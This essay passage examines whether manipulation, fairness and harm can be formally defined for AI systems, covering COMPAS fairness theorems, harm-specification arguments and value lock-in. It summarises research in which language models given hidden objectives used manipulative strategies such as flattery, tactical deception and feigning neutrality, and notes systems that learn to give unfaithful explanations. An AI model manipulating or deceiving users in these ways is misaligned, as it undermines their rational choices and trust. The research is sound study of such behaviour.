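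Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more cues does not necessarily make manipulation more successful. Their evidence is strongest in the policy studies, the only ones in which they counted cues. Their measure of effects also includes people who changed their minds because of a good argument, which is why they call it "persuasive" efficacy. So the finance results show that the model influenced investment choices, but not how much of that influence was manipulation.

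The 8.8% figure depends heavily on the definition of manipulation. Participants did not know that the model was pursuing a goal, so nearly all its responses could count as manipulation under the hidden-influence account, with or without a cue. The cue list would also miss a savings assistant that raised transfers with cheerful messages tailored to each customer. But it might flag a true and open warning about a real danger, which is not manipulation under either the hidden-influence account or the trickery account.

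The benchmark in Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, has fifteen categories, which the researchers call strategies:

| Type | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Information | Fabrication, faking authority, doubling down, denying facts, obfuscation, blaming the user's perspective |
| Emotion | Confirming the user's errors, flattery and excessive empathy, false urgency, creating dependence, emotional blackmail |
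| Strategy | Bluffing, feigned concessions, tactical deception, posing as neutral or less capable |

The researchers define manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with rational deliberation. They tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios. Each model received a hidden objective and held a four-turn conversation with GPT-4o, which played the user. The model wrote its reasoning before each reply. An AI judge read the reasoning and the replies and scored each strategy from 0 to 10. The researchers instructed the judge to count even one extra empathetic sentence if the model had planned it as a strategy. The same sentence could therefore count as manipulative in one conversation but not in another, as on Klenk's account.

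Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 points out of 150. Flattery, tactical deception and posing as neutral were the most common strategies. Doubling down and denying facts never appeared.

The manipulation scores also had a correlation of about −0.89 with the simulated user's resistance. This is weak evidence about real people, because the simulated user had instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the model targeted one of the user's weaknesses, and the same judge scored both manipulation and resistance.

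The judge's scores correlated at only 0.459 with those of human annotators, even after Yue and colleagues adjusted for how generously each annotator scored. The annotators all received the same training and definitions, but some pairs who scored the same conversations still used the scale very differently.

This approach could miss manipulation that a model doesn't plan in writing. If a savings assistant had simply learned that certain passages raise transfers, its written reasoning might contain no strategy, but Baron or Klenk could still call the assistant manipulative.

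Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, introduce PUPPET, a framework that identifies manipulation by how hidden the influence is, whether it exploits vulnerabilities, and whether it targets the individual. They do not require all of these features, or any fixed set of them, although they also describe a hidden objective as critical. They judge separately whether the manipulation is right or wrong, so a system can manipulate someone for her own good.

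In one study, 1,035 people in the UK and the US talked to GPT-4o about an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. The six conditions varied in whether the model manipulated, whether it used the person's profile, and whether its hidden goal was harmful or beneficial. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Scores from existing methods of detecting manipulation did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5.

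The savings assistant has all three PUPPET features, whether or not it harms the customer. But Shen and colleagues don't say how many features are enough, so the framework is more useful for describing a case than for deciding whether it is manipulation. Someone who thinks manipulation has to be harmful would exclude the conversations with beneficial goals. Someone who accepts the pressure account would want to test open nagging, which a design based on hidden goals leaves out.

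The EU's AI Act is narrower. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, it prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Whether the prohibition covered the savings assistant would depend largely on whether a court considered a year of bad sleep significant harm.

### One contested concept or several concepts

Philosophers of manipulation may be describing different things that share a name, rather than disagreeing about a single concept as Gallie's contestants do. Peer pressure and misdirection work in different ways, and each account works best for the examples that inspired it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says we should accept that there are two irreducibly different forms of manipulation only reluctantly, after looking hard for something they have in common. Philosophers have been looking since the 1970s, but no proposal has won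 general agreement.

If the bank's advisers restated their dispute without the word "manipulation", as they could with "harm", some of it would probably disappear. But they would still disagree about whether a bank may use a customer's fear in this way. So the rivalry seems to arise partly because several concepts share a word, and partly from a real dispute, close to the kind Gallie described, about which kinds of influence people should not use on each other.

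To the extent that "manipulation" covers several concepts, an engineer can leave the word out and specify each concept separately. The specification can say that the assistant must state no false figures, must not make customers worse off for refusing, and must tell them how it chooses messages. It could also require that the choice of message never depend on how earlier messages affected transfers. A verifier could check this last condition by tracing data through the program, without modelling anyone's mind. But the condition would not guarantee that messages reveal good reasons, because a program that sent the poverty passages to every customer would satisfy it.

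To the extent that the dispute is real, the bank also has to defend its list. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that leads people to call an influence manipulative, then asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. That makes the argument clearer, but people can still give different answers. Cass Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the ordinary concept, but he proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that. A regulator can use an approximate definition because courts and officials interpret it afterwards, whereas a verifier needs the exact condition beforehand.

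The bank can't avoid taking sides by forbidding everything that any account counts as manipulation. The broadest account counts every non-rational influence, and even a plain table has to put one figure first, which can affect what people choose. The bank therefore has to reject at least that account if its assistant is to tell customers anything.

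## Fairness measures that cannot all be satisfied

Defining fairness, like defining manipulation, requires a choice between rival accounts, and for fairness this follows from a theorem. Computer scientists have stated several ideas of fair prediction as exact statistical conditions and proved that, in most realistic cases, no prediction method can meet all of them.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The proofs grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, calculates a score from 1 to 10 without asking about race. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to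 have been labelled high-risk (Green, 2021, *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*). Northpointe replied that the label meant the same for both races, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group reoffended.

Both claims were correct, but they concerned different measures. If "flagged" means that the tool labels someone high-risk, the three most important measures are:

- Precision: of the people flagged, the share who reoffend.
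- True-positive rate: of the people who reoffend, the share flagged.
- False-positive rate: of the people who do not reoffend, the share flagged.

Each measure becomes a criterion of fairness when it is required to be equal for all groups. Northpointe defended COMPAS on the grounds that its precision was equal across groups, and ProPublica attacked it for its unequal error rates. Both sides could appeal to the principle "treat like cases alike". Under equal precision, people count as alike if they are equally likely to reoffend, whereas under equal error rates they count as alike if they later behave the same way.

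### Two groups of a thousand people

Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people. In group A 50% reoffend and in group B 20% do. These percentages are the groups' base rates. The tool has a precision of 0.8 and a true-positive rate of 0.8 in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
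| Precision | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| True-positive rate | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

In each group, 20% of the people the tool flags will not reoffend, so Northpointe would call it fair. ProPublica would call it unfair, because among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

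Nobody can tune this difference away while the other two measures stay at 0.8. If p is the base rate and N the size of the group, then:

```
true positives   =  TPR × p × N
false positives  =  true positives × (1 − precision) / precision
FPR              =  false positives / ((1 − p) × N)

so   FPR  =  p/(1 − p)  ×  (1 − precision)/precision  ×  TPR

Group A:   0.5/0.5  ×  0.2/0.8  ×  0.8  =  0.20
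Group B:   0.2/0.8  ×  0.2/0.8  ×  0.8  =  0.05
```

Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) and applied it to the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County. The base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At those rates, any tool with equal precision and equal true-positive rates for both groups would have a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap with COMPAS was wider, partly because it also flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

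The identity allows all three criteria to be met in one important case, when precision is 100% and the false-positive rate is therefore zero in every group. A tool that flagged half the reoffenders in each group and nobody else would satisfy all three, despite missing the other half. Courts do not have such a tool, and the three criteria conflict when base rates differ and each group has some correct and some mistaken flags.

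Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. One of their conditions is calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3, 30% should reoffend, and so on for every score. The others are that reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders should too. Call these averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so:

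```
p  =  p·x + (1 − p)·y        which gives        p·(1 − x)  =  (1 − p)·y
```

If x and y are the same for both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both only when x is 1 and y is 0, which means prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The argument does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as well as a computer's.

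### What it costs to equalise

The identity also gives the price of each choice. Here are two ways of equalising the false-positive rates in the example:

| Choice | Group | Precision | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep precision equal | A | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| | B | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Keep true-positive rates equal | A | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| | B | 50% | 80% | 20% |

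The tool could achieve the first result by flagging a random quarter of the people it would have flagged in group A, but it would then miss 400 reoffenders there instead of 100. The second result would require flagging another 120 people in group B who would not reoffend, which would not help anyone in group A.

Real tools allow less crude options, such as a different cutoff score for each group. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be best to give up equal precision, and shows that even a small difference in precision allows many more combinations of error rates. If precision had to stay equal in Broward County, the tool would have to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend to bring the false-positive rate for Black defendants down to the rate for white defendants.

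### Whether the measures are requirements of fairness

These theorems are about ratios. They do not show that fairness is essentially contested, because conditions can conflict without anyone having a good reason to accept them all. They also do not show that each measure is a legitimate conception of fairness. Statistical parity, another proposed criterion, requires a tool to flag the same share of each group. A tool that predicted perfectly would violate parity, because it would flag 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Most people would then reject parity as a test for this job rather than call perfect prediction unfair.

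The philosopher Brian Hedden extends this reasoning to nearly all the criteria. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines that people receive coins at random, each with a label stating its chance of landing heads, and then go at random to one of two rooms. Someone has to predict whose coins will land heads. She reads each label, gives that number as the score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Hedden's example has 20 people in each room, and the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

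| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Land heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Precision | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| True-positive rate | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |
| False-positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |

All three measures differ between the rooms, even though the base rates are equal. Yet it's hard to see how the method could be unfair to anyone for being in room B. It doesn't use the room to make predictions, and no other method could predict better. It makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are closer to even. Hedden concludes that none of these criteria is necessary for fairness. Of the eleven he considers, he rules out all but calibration within groups, including both Northpointe's criterion and ProPublica's.

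If he is right, the theorems do not reveal a dilemma, since a tool can violate all the other criteria and still be fair. He accepts that a violation may be evidence of unfairness, such as indirect reliance on race. He also thinks calibration is probably not enough for fairness, which seems right. A tool that gave everyone their group's base rate as a score, say 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, would be perfectly calibrated while ignoring every other fact about them.

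Critics mostly object to the rooms example. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply she wrote with three colleagues, which argues that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone think a tool is unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it at reasonable cost. On their view, past injustice can give people reasons to care about unequal performance, even if those reasons would not exist in every possible world.

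The coin example can't refute that, because nobody has oppressed the people in room B, but it does refute the claim that equal error rates are part of what fairness means in every setting. A general-purpose formal definition that required equal error rates would have to assume that claim. Someone who still wants equal error rates for defendants has to argue from the history and treatment of those defendants, and a verifier has no access to that argument.

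### Looking beyond the prediction

Green thinks the debate starts too late because it treats the prediction in isolation and asks whether the tool judges people by a uniform standard. He calls this "formal" fairness and compares it to a college that judges all applicants by their grades and test scores. The college treats similar applicants similarly, but if Black children have had worse schools, it also passes that inequality on. Green recommends a "substantive" approach, which would reduce both the social inequalities that produce different base rates and the damage to people who get a bad score.

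If the base rates became equal, the criteria would no longer have to conflict. If a high score led to help instead of jail, an unnecessary flag might do a person little harm, and might even benefit him. These reforms would lower the stakes of the choice between criteria, but Green's description of them as an escape from the impossibility is a little strong. A judge who has to decide about bail tomorrow, with today's base rates, still can't have both equal precision and equal error rates.

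His point about the narrow frame also applies to the data. COMPAS counts a person as reoffending if police arrest him again, so a "false positive" may have committed another crime without being arrested, and a "true positive" may be innocent. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the gap between the groups' measured base rates will be larger or smaller than the real gap, and a result proved for arrests will not automatically hold for crimes.

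### Different theories behind the measures

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, offer a way to tell which disputes better measurement could end. They separate a theoretical understanding of something from its operationalization, the procedure used to measure it. Sometimes the procedure is bad. For example, a British benefits system added up the wages a claimant received within a one-month period. If her employer paid her £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April, the system could calculate her monthly earnings as £2,000 and cut her benefits. Everyone can agree that this is a mistake because they all mean the same thing by monthly income.

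Jacobs and Wallach think that equal precision and equal error rates, the two measures in the COMPAS dispute, reflect different understandings of fairness, even though they look like two ways of measuring the same thing. Choosing between them therefore means choosing between values, and putting the choice in mathematical terms hides it from the people it affects most. The same problem arises for definitions that require a system to treat similar individuals similarly, since people also disagree about what makes two individuals similar. According to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), researchers studying newer systems have still often focused on how to measure unfairness without settling what they mean by it in a given context.

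Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an "essentially contested construct", meaning that people understand it in several ways, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. This is weaker than Gallie's thesis, since they do not claim that the dispute is endless, and it is close to the ordinary distinction between a concept and its conceptions. It is still enough to support their diagnosis. However, Hedden's argument gives some reason to doubt it, because an understanding of fairness can be sincere and widespread and still be wrong.

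A manuscript from September 2026 shows how far the disagreement can extend. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, take six conceptions of justice from Western philosophy and ask what each would put in place of COMPAS:

| Conception | What the system would do |
|---|---|
| Capitalism | Put a price on release and process the payment, as bail already does in part |
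| Socialism | Assess what the defendant and his dependants need, such as care for a child |
| Fundamental rights | State the grounds for detention and hear challenges to them, without predicting anything |
| Utilitarianism | Weigh the harm of detention against the harm of release, using predictions of reoffending |
| Communitarianism | Apply the standards of the community concerned |
| Social justice | Measure what the affected groups help to choose, if they want a system at all |

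Prediction is central only to the utilitarian version, which Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka think is the closest to COMPAS. A defender of fundamental rights objects that a defendant can contest an accusation about what he did, but not a calculation of what he is likely to do. Equalising the errors would not answer that objection. The six designs are sketches, and the paper deliberately takes no position on which conception is best. It shows that people can reasonably start from different conceptions, but it doesn't show that argument could never change their minds.

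### A choice the bank cannot prove away

Suppose the bank uses its assistant to predict which customers will run short of money in retirement, and sends the passages about poverty only to those it flags. A false positive is then a customer who is worried needlessly. If groups A and B are customers with the same figures as before, the bank might try to be fair by requiring all three measures to be equal for both groups. It took a similar approach to "serious loss" when it kept losses below every permissible line. But here no useful program with realistic errors could meet the specification, as the bank can show with a line of algebra before it writes any code.

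The algebra also makes the disagreement about fairness more specific. At equal precision, lowering group A's false-positive rate to 5% would spare 75 customers needless worry but leave another 300 without a warning they need. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad the worry is, how useful the warning is, and whether it matters that the burden falls on one group. Dobbe and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's term "hard choices" for cases like this, in which the options differ in kind and neither is simply better, though the choice may matter a great deal. Some customers might ask why the warning has to be frightening. If the bank sent a plain offer of free advice instead, the false-positive rates would still be 20% and 5%, but there would be much less reason to equalise them.

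## Is a complete definition of harm impossible?

The fairness theorems show that several definitions conflict, but engineers can still satisfy any one of them. Young makes a more sweeping claim about harm, that no definition of it can be complete. People who call a definition of harm impossible may mean any of three things:

- No definition gives the right answer in every possible case.
- No definition is good enough for a bounded task, such as sending customers messages about their savings.
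- No definition is acceptable to everyone it affects.

A definition can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others. A lift's safety specification may give the wrong answer about chatbots that imitate the dead, but this doesn't make the lift dangerous, because it can't build such a chatbot. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that incompleteness alone does not make a specification unsafe, because the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system. People can also reject a correct definition or accept a mistaken one. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* treats the difficulty of agreeing on a specification as separate from the difficulty of writing it down. It adds that we know little about which specifications people prefer, and perhaps little about which ones we prefer ourselves.

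### Young's four levels

Young considers four increasingly sophisticated ways of specifying harm, the simplest of which is a list of harmful states. Chemotherapy may be bad for a patient in palliative care and good for one who hopes to be cured, so a list that ignores context will misclassify one of these cases. Young also thinks such lists are circular, because nobody can write one without already knowing what harm is.

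At the next level, the system predicts whether a state will turn out to be harmful. Checking its predictions requires knowing which states were harmful, and some harms, such as algorithmic bias, may take years to discover. The third level is a set of rules that engineers can formally verify. A robot might follow every rule and still cause psychological harm if its designers had no category for it.

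More context, time or categories would reduce these problems. The fourth level is supposed to show that they can never disappear. Let O be the true classification of states as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures uncertainty about the classification, and the mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes:

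```
H(O)     =  − Σ p(o) log₂ p(o)
I(O;I)   =  H(O) − H(O|I)
```

H(O|I) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the specification. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the entropy of a fair coin toss. Young's theorem is that I(O;I) is less than H(O) whenever harm is external to the specification.

In the proof sketch, O contains information that is not in I because O is external. A perfect specification would determine O completely, which would contradict this. Young compares a specification to a map, which cannot contain all the information about its territory.

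### Copying the labels

The first step assumes what the proof is supposed to show. If harm is external, something other than the specification determines which states are harmful, but the specification could still identify exactly those states. For example, a pharmacy's software can contain an exact copy of the list of controlled drugs, even though the government decides what is on it.

Suppose the savings assistant can send only four messages, all equally likely, and a regulator decides which ones are harmful. The bank copies the regulator's decisions:

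| Message | Regulator's label (O) | Bank's table (I) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table of projections | Harmless | Harmless |
| Offer of free advice | Harmless | Harmless |
| Passage about poverty | Harmful | Harmful |
| False deadline | Harmful | Harmful |

Half the messages are harmful, so H(O) is 1 bit. The bank's table determines every label, so H(O|I) is 0 and I(O;I) is also 1 bit. The two quantities are equal, so the theorem is false as stated. If the regulator had called all four messages harmless, both quantities would be 0, and the theorem would still fail because 0 is not less than 0.

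A short rule can classify infinitely many states, although a table cannot list them all. Divisibility by two, for example, sorts every whole number into even or odd. But there are more ways to label infinitely many states than there are finite specifications, so some labellings have no finite specification. This might be the start of a better proof of impossibility, but someone would have to show that harm is one of those labellings.

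Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, restates the theorem with the added condition that H(O) is above zero, which excludes the case where every message is harmless. Young also derives the inequality from the externality of harm and the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing evidence cannot add information about its source. If an author writes the specification from evidence E, then I(O;I) is at most I(O;E). But processing can preserve all the information, as copying does, so the four-message table is still a counterexample.

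The argument works with a different assumption, that the evidence itself leaves some uncertainty about harm:

```
if  H(O|E) > 0,   then   I(O;I)  ≤  I(O;E)  <  H(O)
```

This argument is valid, but it no longer relies on externality. Someone has to show separately that the evidence about harm always leaves some question open.

The later paper also reports a proof that a simplified form of "semantic self-verification" is NP-complete. The task is to decide whether ambiguous terms have a consistent interpretation under given constraints. No known method does this quickly in every case, but that does not show that a correct definition is impossible.

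### Disagreement and truth

Young suggests estimating the entropy H(O) from how much people disagree when they label cases. In one example, people's labels for 1,000 medical triage scenarios have an entropy of 0.8 bits, and the system's predictions capture 0.4 bits of it. The remaining 0.4 bits show that the system's alignment is imperfect.

On this reading, O is what a randomly chosen person would say about a case, which may differ from the truth. The inequality holds whenever people label the same case differently, because one definition cannot match them all. Suppose that in half the cases three-quarters of people say "harmful", and in the other half three-quarters say "harmless". H(O) is 1 bit, but a definition that always matches the majority label captures only about 0.19 bits, and no fixed definition can capture more. This supports the claim that no definition is acceptable to everyone,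 but it doesn't show that the majority is ever wrong.

Young also divides I(O;I) by H(O) to get a "safety-capability ratio", and treats a higher ratio as a sign of better alignment. This ratio can't measure safety on its own. If the bank reversed every label in its table, the assistant could send the false deadline but not the free advice, yet the ratio would still be 1 because reversed labels carry just as much information.

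The framework also assumes that every state has a true label. If harm has open texture, some states have no true label, so O is undefined for them. Young could add a third label, "undetermined", but a table could copy that label too.

The paper's three conjectures concern semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about what a word means. If "harm" is equally likely to mean physical injury, emotional distress or economic damage, its semantic entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

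According to one conjecture, no formal system can guarantee alignment if the semantic entropy is above zero. Young's argument for this assumes that H(O) is at least as large as the semantic entropy, which is not generally true. For a program that can only display the time, all three meanings classify every action as harmless, so H(O) is 0 even when the semantic entropy is above zero.

Another conjecture is that a system with ambiguous criteria cannot fully trust them. Young appeals to Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But that limit applies even when the system's concepts are exact, and engineers can use a separate program to check the system's work.

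The remaining conjecture is that no finite learning process can produce a complete model of an ambiguous concept. This is plausible if "complete" means exact, but no finite number of flips can establish a coin's exact bias either. A survey of about 9,600 randomly chosen people will usually estimate the share who count distress as harm to within one percentage point, which may be precise enough for a designer.

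Young's fullest example is a system that can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. It could minimise the total harm or the worst harm to any one patient. A programmer can easily define either goal, so the difficulty is choosing between them.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a lower bound on how much information a specified reward function must share with the true one to reach a given level of safety. It assumes, among other things, that the values of different outcomes are independent, so we could infer nothing about how bad a broken right arm is from how bad a broken left arm is. Harm is more regular than that, so a real specification might need much less information. Even under this assumption, the paper shows that a safe specification can require a prohibitive amount of information, not that none exists.

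### New kinds of things and fixed variables

A better argument starts from the fact that engineers write a specification over a fixed set of variables. Beckers and colleagues, for example, define harm within a given causal model. They prove that deciding whether an act harmed someone is DP-complete, which means it can take a very long time in a large model. But there is always an answer, and it depends only on the variables in the model. If two situations have the same values v for all those variables, the definition has to treat them alike:

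```
if  v(situation 1) = v(situation 2),   then   verdict 1 = verdict 2
```

If one situation is harmful and the other is not, the definition is wrong about at least one of them. The company's list of harms failed this way with the sales firm's simulated customer, because no entry recorded whether a simulation existed. The repaired version of Young's argument also works here, because the recorded variables leave the question of harm open.

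de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, examines what happens when a system changes its variables. An ontology, in this sense, is a system's model of what exists and how it behaves. Suppose a system has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so its goal may no longer have a definite meaning.

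De Blanc proposes translating each state in the new model into states in the old one and giving it their value. In one test, a system's goal was to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which had four places in its old model and five in its new one. A program searched for the translation that best allowed each model to reproduce the other's predictions. It matched each end of the corridor in the new model with the same end in the old one, so the system would still go to the right-hand end.

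The translation works well here because both corridors have a right-hand end. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four places, the same translation would give the fourth of the five places a value of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. These numbers come from the structure of the two models and may not match what the person who set the goal wanted. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. He also considers defining goals by what the system perceives, since the set of possible perceptions stays fixed, but rejects this because people care about the world and a system could manipulate its own inputs.

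*The Specification Trap* argues that AI systems can make their own specifications obsolete. A system trained to be "transparent" by giving clear explanations may learn to give convincing ones that do not reflect how it works. Similarly, an assistant may get explicit consent from users only because it has learned to cultivate their trust. The paper describes this kind of consent as a new ethical category, which is doubtful, because courts have long set aside agreements obtained through undue influence. But a specification that records only whether the user clicked "yes" would still fail to distinguish such consent from consent freely given.

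None of this proves that every set of variables leaves out something relevant to harm. Waismann's point that no description of a thing is complete gives a reason to expect it, but the missing feature must also affect whether someone is harmed. Cases such as the simulated customer make it plausible that such a feature will appear over an open-ended future, but they do not show that one will appear in a narrow task.

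### Rules that do not apply themselves

Another argument that a complete definition is impossible draws on a passage in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. The passage raises the paradox that no rule could determine what to do, because any action can be made to fit the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the most widely discussed commentary is a 1982 book by Saul Kripke.

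Kripke's main example is addition. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. We assume that she means addition by "plus", but her past answers also fit a function called "quus":

```
x quus y  =  x + y    if x and y are both below 57
          =  5        otherwise
```

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that people ordinarily think what they meant by a word in the past determines how they should use it now. Kripke's sceptic asks which fact about a speaker's past makes 125, rather than 5, the correct answer to 68 + 57. If she says she was following a rule about counting, the sceptic asks how she knows what "counting" meant. Kripke presents this argument without endorsing it, and scholars disagree about whether it is faithful to Wittgenstein.

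If this argument showed that nobody can specify harm, it would also show that nobody can specify a circuit that adds two numbers. Engineers specify such circuits every day, and nobody doubts that they mean addition rather than quus. One response, which Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, is that a word's correct use depends on a community whose members apply it in the same way. People trained in arithmetic apply "plus" to new numbers in the same way, but people who learned the word "harm" together still disagree about the savings assistant. That difference matters for a specification, but the earlier arguments about new cases and contested concepts already explain it without the rule-following paradox.

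### Metis AI and contested norms

Li combines several of these arguments in *Metis AI*. The Greek word "metis" means practical knowledge of particular situations, and Li thinks that some of this knowledge is destroyed when it is formalized. His example is an oncologist planning treatment with a patient and her family. What "quality of life" means to the patient may take shape only during the conversation, in which case nobody could have written it down beforehand.

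This is a good reason not to fix the content of her treatment plan in advance. But a specification can require the conversation to take place and forbid the software from ordering a treatment that the doctor and patient have not chosen. Li similarly recommends that people lead such tasks and AI support them.

Li is less convincing when he says that essentially contested concepts "resist operationalization by their nature". One of his cases is a law that prohibits "unjustified disparate impact" in lending but does not specify which of more than thirty proposed fairness metrics to use. Researchers have therefore operationalized fairness many times. As Li also emphasises, the lender's problem is choosing a metric and justifying that choice.

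His claim is also difficult to test. He accepts that simple tax preparation has largely moved out of the metis category and that simple content moderation is moving out. He says a task moves when its main difficulty turns out to be recognising patterns. But if every task that software learns to do leaves the category, no success with an individual task could count against his view that the category is permanent.

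Value pluralism is a more general reason to expect disagreement. *The Specification Trap* follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single utility function can represent them all. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* uses impossibility theorems from ethics to argue against utility functions for AI. Both arguments apply best to systems that must rank every outcome. A safety specification only has to separate acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones, although people may still disagree about which outcomes are acceptable.

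### Which claim survives

The claim that no definition is right in every possible case remains a well-supported philosophical thesis, but it is not a theorem. Its best support is the argument from fixed variables. The claim could still be false if there are objective moral facts and one finite definition happens to match them all.

Some bounded tasks do have a good enough definition of harm. The program that displays the time is one example, and the four-message assistant is a slightly more useful one if we accept the regulator's labels. For a system that can take almost any action in almost any setting, an adequate specification might be too long to write. Whether it is too long depends on what the system can do, and none of these arguments shows where the limit lies.

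The claim that no definition is acceptable to everyone is probably true of most disputed uses of "harm", but a single objector is enough to make it true, and companies and governments rarely need unanimity. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi proves a lower bound on the communication needed for people and AI systems to reach approximate agreement about many objectives. The bound shows that agreement can take a lot of communication, but it doesn't show that agreement is impossible. People can also accept a definition as a working rule while thinking it is wrong about harm, just as drivers accept a speed limit they would have set differently.

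## Does freezing a definition lock in values?

A definition is frozen when a system keeps enforcing it and no working procedure can revise it. Critics of formal definitions worry that freezing a definition of harm would also preserve the values of whoever wrote it, long after other people had rejected them. A speed limit is not frozen in this sense, because a council can change it, and that is partly why drivers can live with a limit they would have set differently.

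### What value lock-in means

In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares the present to the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period in ancient China when rival moral outlooks competed. He warns that new technology could end today's moral diversity. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes the passage and replies that the period is also known as the Warring States, so moral diversity may have its own drawbacks.

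Lock-in sounds like a state that a society cannot leave. But in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that this leaves out an important case, in which rulers could change their values but never do. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. On their account, global value lock-in happens at a time if:

- before that time, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values;
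- after it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

MacAskill accepts that this account gives no sharp line between lock-in and other lasting effects. But it shows that freezing a definition is not lock-in by itself, because lock-in depends on what powerful actors will value later.

### From a definition to lock-in

Suppose a regulator decides that a bank's message is harmful if and only if it contains a false figure or causes the customer to lose money. The savings assistant's passages about poverty are harmless by this definition. For the definition to lock in values, four things would have to happen:

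1. Every bank adopts it.
2. Software enforces it reliably, and no employee can override the result.
3. It shapes what banks do and the data people use to judge them. Banks design their messages to pass, and complaint forms offer only two boxes, "false figure" and "lost money". After some years the records show hardly any other kind of harm, because nobody has recorded any.
4. The regulator loses any practical way to amend it, perhaps because the banks can veto changes.

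If any one of these steps is missing, the definition is just an ordinary bad rule. If only one bank used it, customers could compare that bank with others. If staff could override the software, they could withdraw a message that was keeping people awake. If the forms had room for customers' own words, the regulator would learn about the dread. If the regulator could still amend the definition, it could correct it next year. In each case customers might suffer for a long time, but people could still find out that the rule was bad, or do something about it.

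Unlike the other steps, the third isn't needed for a rule to last. People might know that the definition was wrong and be unable to change it. That would be bad, but the people in charge would still hold other values and would act on them if they could. For the values to last too, the third step is needed, unless the enforcing system has itself become the most powerful actor, since its values would then be the ones that mattered.

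MacAskill describes how a government that dominated the world could lock in its values. It could train an AI system to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, put the system in charge of police and military robots, and store copies in several places. It could also reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had kept its goals. MacAskill compares this last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, instead of asking the Supreme Court. The system would need no formal definitions, because it could interpret the constitution much as its authors did. So freezing a definition is not necessary for locking in values, nor is it sufficient.

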